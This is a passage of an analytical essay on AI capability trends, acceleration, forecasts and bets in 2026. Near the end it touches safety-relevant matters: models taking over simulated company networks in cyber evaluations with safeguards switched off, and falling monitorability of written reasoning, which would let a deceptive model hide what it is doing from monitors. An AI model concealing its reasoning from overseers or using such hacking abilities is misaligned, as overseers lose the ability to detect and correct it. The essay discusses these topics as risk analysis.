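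The measure also becomes less precise for the most capable models. The new set has 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from under 3 hours to over 12. A few months later Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guessed from other scores that Mythos Preview would have a horizon of about 40 hours, longer than the longest task in the set. Once the best models exceed a test's range, it can't show whether they got there by a jump.

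### Three weeks or seven months

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because it considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. Two analyses then combined the public test results and reached very different conclusions about whether the model's capabilities were a jump or followed the existing trend.

| | *How good is Mythos?* (May) | Epoch AI (June) |
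|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's lead over the trend | 0.75 months | 7 months |
| Uncertainty | 90th percentile of 2.6 months | 3 to 13 months |
| GPT-5.5's lead over the trend | 1.4 months | 3 months |
| Tests | A handful | About fifteen |
| How it combined them | Median across tests | One index |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes much of its larger figure to big gains on a few tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, in which models must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The May analysis used neither test, and its median would also have given little weight to a few very large gains. For example, if a model is one month ahead on five tests and twelve months ahead on two, its median lead is one month and its average lead is about four.

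The two analyses also disagree about whether some tests could still show a jump. On CyberGym, where a model has to crash a program by using a particular flaw, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treats these similar scores as the best evidence against a large jump, because much higher scores still seemed possible. Epoch suspects that they weren't. Leading models can crash the programs more than 95% of the time if any flaw counts, and the instructions don't make it very clear that only one does. Some of the 17 points that Mythos Preview missed may therefore reflect confusing instructions rather than a lack of skill.

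There were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had an early one that was very close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners had a much stronger one. According to the May analysis, no model had completed the institute's harder network, Cooling Tower. By June, Epoch had reported that the stronger version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch has the better case on building attacks, since it had harder tests and results for the right version. But the evidence for a jump in finding flaws, another part of hacking, is a lot weaker. At 21 organisations Epoch examined, the number of serious recorded flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. More searching could explain much of this spike, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily checked piece of software, it found one minor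 flaw and raised four false alarms.

There was a similar dispute about general ability. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, fitted only to Anthropic's models, Mythos Preview was five to seven months ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* estimated its score on Epoch's version and found a lead of about one month, or two after replacing a flawed coding test with a better one. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more long, unsupervised tasks. He would watch that index more closely because those skills could speed up AI research. This seems sensible, but it selects a measure for its relevance to one particular danger, and people with other purposes, such as a school choosing an AI tutor, would select a different one.

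The May analysis dated Mythos Preview from its announcement but other models from their general release, and this difference alone could account for a jump of a month or two. Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance or an unusually large training run, neither of which would keep progress above the old trend.

### A faster slope at Anthropic

By autumn there was better evidence that the trend itself had become steeper. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

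The figure depends on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Ben Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to take a good deal on trust.

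Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold in the middle of this range. It is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while Anthropic's filing for its public offering said only that it might do so imminently. The estimate of 1.9 doesn't settle the question, because its interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, includes values on both sides of the threshold. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

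Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that a doubling of progress implies a far larger change behind it. A model's capability depends on computing power as well as better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace, and Cotra allows for 2 to 3. Finding better methods also takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

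speed of finding methods = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Without more computing power, making AI progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra estimates that labour would need to speed up about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

In the spring, Todd had cited Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive, enough to speed up progress about 1.2 times. If that estimate and Cotra's are roughly right, researchers' effective labour grew about sixfold in half a year, while the pace of progress less than doubled. Both estimates are rough, and the square root assumes a very simple model of research, but someone who watched only the index could miss most of the change in how the research gets done.

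### What the loss predicts

OpenAI published a different measure in November. When a language model trains, it repeatedly predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Sebastian Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the model's loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct token. Lower loss is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should track this number and build shared safety standards around it.

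overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The middle column below converts each into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
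| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

GPT-4 and a model that solves open problems in mathematics differ by seven percentage points. Such small changes can matter partly because their effects multiply across tokens, as the chances of success do across the steps in the ten-step task. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model with a loss of 0.76 nats per token assigns the correct text about 3 million times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.91 does.

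The loss itself, however, has fallen unevenly over time. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The loss also misses much of the improvement in ability. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Reasoning models arrived in that period, and Epoch found its one-off jump when they did. Developers achieved that jump mostly through training after the prediction stage, which the loss doesn't measure. Toby Ord suspects that the sudden drop in 2026 is an artefact, partly because OpenAI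 measured loss on computer code and newer models train on more of it. He may be right, though in tests on open models, using ordinary web text instead made little difference to how well loss tracked ability.

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a level of loss that nobody goes below until they can understand and monitor their models better. This has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it also accounts for better training methods, which lower the loss without extra computing. But Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, so companies could set a precise limit just above 0.68 without knowing what dangers lay below it.

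Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much such a limit could slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. Among models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace. Companies might also find ways to raise the measured loss without making a model less able. In an extreme case, a model that never writes the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be highly capable.

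### Networks and theorems

The clearest jumps of 2026 were in completing whole tasks. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start, but the designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one.

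When a long chain of steps is scored pass/fail, a fast but steady rise in skill would change the score from never passing to always passing. So this result is poor evidence that skill itself jumped, but much better evidence that a defender's situation can change within one generation of models.

AI's mathematical ability changed in a similar way. Patel (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026) recalls that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026, a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Huxiu's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026) reports that the proof came with about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and that the maintainers of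 Lean and its mathematics library confirmed the next day that the proof was correct.

OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before solutions began to appear one after another. Steady progress could produce this pattern if many problems are about equally hard. Suppose there are 1,000 open problems whose difficulty follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and a model solves every problem below its own ability. As its ability rises from 7 to 8, 9 and 10, the number of problems it has solved rises from 1 to 23, 159 and 500. Someone who saw only the early results might have concluded that AI was of little use for open problems.

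Patel expects AI research to follow the same pattern. Ord has objected that current systems prove things but show little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel answers that AI companies care less about deep questions than mathematicians do, and would gain enormously from a machine that tries one well-defined improvement after another. This answer is good for improvements that the company can test cheaply, but weaker for ideas that only a full-size training run can test.

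### Which of these changes matter for risk

Time horizons and capability indexes have mostly followed trends, which have become steeper. Success on complete tasks, such as taking over a network or proving a theorem, has sometimes gone from near zero to routine between one model and the next. Harm usually depends on complete tasks, so these jumps matter to the people who have to respond, even when the underlying skill improved gradually.

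Graded measures still give better warning. Counting steps on The Last Ones would have shown Opus 4.6 coming close before April 2026, when an evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would have reported nothing but failures. Even then, there was little time to act. Mythos Preview completed that small, weakly defended network in April, and OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, which can beat the hardest network, in early September, less than one six-month response cycle later.

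High scores in mathematics are much weaker evidence of danger. A real AI has now helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Sable could prove in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, but it has not taken over the world. A takeover would also require an AI to hide what it was doing, and the loss may be a more useful guide to whether it could. Huxiu describes OpenAI research that found that as loss falls, models can do more complex reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has also seen some decline in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its written reasoning. If that continues, monitors meant to catch a deceptive model will have less reasoning to read with each improvement in prediction, whether or not any test of hacking or mathematics shows a jump.

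## What bets and forecasts show

People can easily argue after a result about whether it was a jump. A bet or dated forecast makes them commit to a prediction beforehand, and several relevant to takeoff have now reached their deadlines.

### A gold medal in mathematics

The best-known bet came out of the 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky and was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records the terms. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed the result.

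The stake was credibility, which Christiano measured in bits, with one bit doubling the odds. Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% probability and Christiano had given it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour, or one bit. Somebody who had trusted the two equally would now favour Yudkowsky two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

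Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit of evidence, a two-to-one update, if an unlikely event happened, and Christiano stood to gain a small fraction of a bit if it didn't. If one of them had exactly the right probability, the bet would on average have moved the odds towards him by only 0.04 or 0.05 bits, so it would take 20 to 25 such bets to gain one bit. A commenter thought that even the two-to-one update was far too strong and suggested a factor of about 1.05, because neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared two guesses that each took a few hours, so it is weak evidence about two theories of AI progress.

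Christiano also wrote down in advance what he would conclude if he lost. He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on gradual scaling. Together with his 8% forecast, those figures imply that he thought a gold medal was about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and 6% likely if it wouldn't.

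Christiano also said that a surprise in machine theorem-proving would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. He would also update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is more or less what happened, since the models that won gold in 2025 all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. An AI had also reached silver-medal standard in 2024. Christiano's general view predicts that a somewhat worse system will precede a better one in this way, but he had left silver medals out of the bet.

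### Why they found so few bets

Christiano would have preferred a bet where Yudkowsky had the more extreme view. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, but couldn't find a clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days".

Yudkowsky named several things he thought were more likely in Christiano's world than in his own, including a doubling of the world economy within four years before the world ends, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect programmers to earn that much, and he didn't expect anyone to spend $10 trillion on a model before people had already faced the alignment problem. He was happy to bet on fast economic growth, but that bet was hard to settle because Yudkowsky could hardly win it until the world was visibly about to end.

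The two views lead to similar predictions about ordinary years and differ mainly about the final few. This makes bets scarce, and an ordinary year that goes as one man expected does little to support his view over the other's.

### Everyone else was surprised too

Estimates like Christiano's 8% didn't come only from people who expect gradual progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters" with excellent records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. The table gives the probabilities the two groups assigned to results that AI later achieved.

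| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Most of these people had no stake in the takeoff debate, and the experts came within a percentage point of Christiano's figure. So his miss is probably stronger evidence of how badly people understood the prospects for AI mathematics than of anything about continuity.

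The participants expected green hydrogen to cost much less by 2024 than it did, so they did not simply underrate new technology. Their median forecasts were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. Individual forecasters also did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This is mild evidence for forecasting by extending past trends, though the rule did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

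### Forecasts that expired early

In January 2026, the best model METR had measured, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

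The new estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra also gave weight to the individual tasks: of the 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time. But steady growth could explain these results without a jump. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would go from 5 hours to 7.7 in the two and a half months between the two models, which is comfortably inside the interval. Cotra's forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 had also mostly been too high rather than too low.

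It may never be clear how accurate the forecast was. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Cotra also suspects that the scale itself becomes unreliable for long tasks. A month-long project may be mostly a collection of shorter tasks, so an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work and keep good notes might be able to continue almost indefinitely. Its measured horizon would then rise sharply even though its underlying skill had improved only a little.

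Much the same thing happened to the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked about a stricter horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the best model was then at 1.5 hours, and that the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. Yet in the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050.

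An earlier forecast fared worse. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a median of 60% by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% in the first year, but a model solved one of the problems roughly a year after the survey.

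### AI 2027, behind schedule and then ahead

The scenario *AI 2027* included many dated numerical predictions, partly so that people could check them. In February 2026, two of its authors reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

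The authors still kept moving their forecasts earlier. One milestone they forecast is the "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They now thought events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

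In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic upset these forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is now speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They all now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress.

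A scenario can be behind in August and ahead in November partly because the basis for grading changed. The earlier grades averaged many measures, while the November figure covers only the speed-up in AI research. That figure also depends on METR's rough estimates for Anthropic. AI's share, 80% of a 90% increase, is 72%, which means a speed-up of about 1.7 times. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 times, which includes other companies' models, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

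Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but that some have gone too far, and he puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complains that they should have moved months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about themselves. He may be right. If a forecaster responds fully to each piece of evidence, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, and Kokotajlo's three revisions in 2026 all went the same way. This is weak evidence, though, because three revisions would all go the same way one time in four by chance.

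### Faster, less continuous or more dangerous

AI has clearly progressed faster than expected in mathematics and, recently, in AI research, though some coding scores were lower than expected. Whether progress beat expectations is one of three questions that people often use results like these to answer at once.

Nearly every forecast above named a date and a level. Progress can reach a level much earlier than forecast either by jumping or by rising smoothly but more steeply than expected, so an early result doesn't show that progress was less continuous than expected.

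Inferring danger from the speed of AI progress is harder still. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) illustrates this with a small pilot of 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, AI would make as much progress in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress was measured by growth in "effective compute", which counts better methods as extra computing power. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so most of the disagreement about speed disappeared.

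Experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the consequences. METR asked them about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of world energy use within one year. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, but a gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to hinder such events.

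The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey of LEAP's experts from May and June 2026. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Many explained that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. But AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. The fivefold difference therefore can't be attributed to speed alone, because the scenarios also differ in how powerful AI becomes.

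In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so its results don't help settle the question of danger by identifying which forecasters to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 study that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger and had them work out why. The worried group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much during the study. One of the most useful questions they found that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

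The two groups were much closer when asked how likely AI was to do humanity severe harm within a thousand years. The sceptics said 30% and the worried group 40%, counting a large fall in population or very low wellbeing as well as extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) calls the sceptics' concern about the next thousand years one of the study's most thought-provoking results. The thousand-year question covers more kinds of harm, so the comparison isn't exact, but a good part of the disagreement between "worried" and "sceptical" people seems to be about when the harm would happen.

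### Two bits apart

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, met on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50% and Erdil puts it at about 20%, so they would give opposite answers if asked for a yes or no.

Kokotajlo and Erdil both called the gap between them modest, and the arithmetic mostly supports them. Kokotajlo's 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so their odds differ by a factor of four, or two bits. In the conversation itself Erdil said 10% to 20%, and at 10% the gap would be about three bits. The worried and sceptical groups in the adversarial collaboration were nearly eight bits apart on their question. Using a label such as "sceptic" for both Erdil at 20% and somebody at 0.12% exaggerates Erdil's distance from Kokotajlo and hides the much greater distance between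 the two sceptics.

Labels can also exaggerate what a person believes. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as someone who thinks AI is likely to kill everybody within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that people will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but that he doesn't think everyone will probably be dead by then.

They disagree most about whether AI could keep improving its own software many times over with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil doubts it could, and thinks the evidence for such a long feedback loop is too thin to justify high confidence. They also disagree about how well later AIs would treat people, and about how much reassurance to take from current ones being mostly pleasant.

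Whether a two-bit difference between forecasts matters depends on the decision. Suppose a government should write an emergency plan if the chance of an explosion is above 5%, and halt the industry if it is above 30%. It should write the plan under either Kokotajlo's or Erdil's forecast, but halt the industry only under Kokotajlo's. Their real conversation was a bit like this, in that both wanted a plan that makes sense and Erdil thought it was too early to pause.

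### Dwarkesh Patel changes his mind

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. By 13 November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel gives three main reasons: AI has progressed rapidly in mathematics, he expects similar progress in AI research, whose results a company can also measure, and AI already seems to be speeding up that research. Besides METR's report, he cites OpenAI's disclosure that the top 10% of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 in one summer. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

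Those last two figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much they gain from it. METR's evidence is better because it concerns the resulting models. Lorica notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a good measure is most of the work of building AGI, since models learn to game a bad one. Patel replied that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He added that improvements on one task tend to carry over to others. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at many other tasks. His reply is reasonable for past breakthroughs but less convincing for the abilities that models still lack, because a model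 can become very good at unfamiliar video games without learning to edit Patel's videos, a task he says GPT-6 can't do.

He imagines as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6. That could happen along a smooth curve, and none of his reasons is a claim about discontinuity.

Patel and *AI 2027* announced new forecasts within eight days of METR's report, and both relied on it. It is impressive that several well-informed people changed their minds in the same month, but if one report persuaded them all, their shift is closer to one piece of evidence than to several. The report covers a single company, and METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

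### Questions that could tell the views apart

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of "powerful AI" arriving on time at about 6%. Anthropic's forecast was vague, so the author first had to work out what the company meant by the term. The author also wished that Anthropic had made predictions about the steps in between. Without such predictions, a forecast can't be shown to be wrong until its final date has passed.

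Even a carefully worded forecasting question can't help settle a disagreement about AI doom if the answer wouldn't change anyone's mind. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster called Eve puts the chance of doom at 3%. Eve also sees a 15% chance that a cyberattack will kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but would keep the doom estimate at 3% whether or not the attack happened.

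A forecasting question also has to be about the outcome of interest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* asked what percentage of panellists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress, and reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is therefore reported as giving "rapid" a 23% chance, even though they think there is no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

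To test a binary view of takeoff against a continuous one, a question has to distinguish sudden jumps from fast progress, which the olympiad bet didn't do. The two questions below are meant to do this. The probabilities in the table are guesses at what a firm believer in each view might say.

- **One big release.** In 2027 or 2028, will any model beat the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by more than a year's worth of progress, at the average pace of the twelve months before? If records fall every three months and progress is twice as fast as in the year before, each new record adds about six months' worth. Steady acceleration on that scale would therefore not produce a "yes".
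- **Unreliable versions first.** Pick 20 long tasks that no public model can complete today. For at least ten of them, will some model succeed in 10% to 90% of attempts at least three months before any model succeeds in more than 90%? Anyone who drops out of the count because no model ever gets that good is replaced by a reserve task chosen in advance.

| Question | Continuous view | Binary view | Evidence from a "yes" | Evidence from a "no" |
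|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 1 bit for binary | 0.1 bits for continuous |
| One big release | 5% | 30% | 2.6 bits for binary | 0.4 bits for continuous |
| Unreliable versions first | 85% | 15% | 2.5 bits for continuous | 2.5 bits for binary |

The question about unreliable versions is the most informative because each side expects to win it. If either set of probabilities is right, it yields about 1.8 bits on average, about forty times as much as the olympiad bet. The cyberattack tests of 2026 show that it could go either way. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which looks like an unreliable version, but GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the hardest network and GPT-6 Astra always did. Pass/fail results can flip while skill rises smoothly, so this question tests whether people get a warning. The question about one big release is a better test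 of whether ability itself jumps.

Yudkowsky might not accept the probabilities in the "binary" column. He could say that the jump that matters comes only at the very end, and give a big release before then a 5% chance, as Christiano might. Whether such a release happened would then not be evidence for either view, so Yudkowsky couldn't count a surprising release in his favour.
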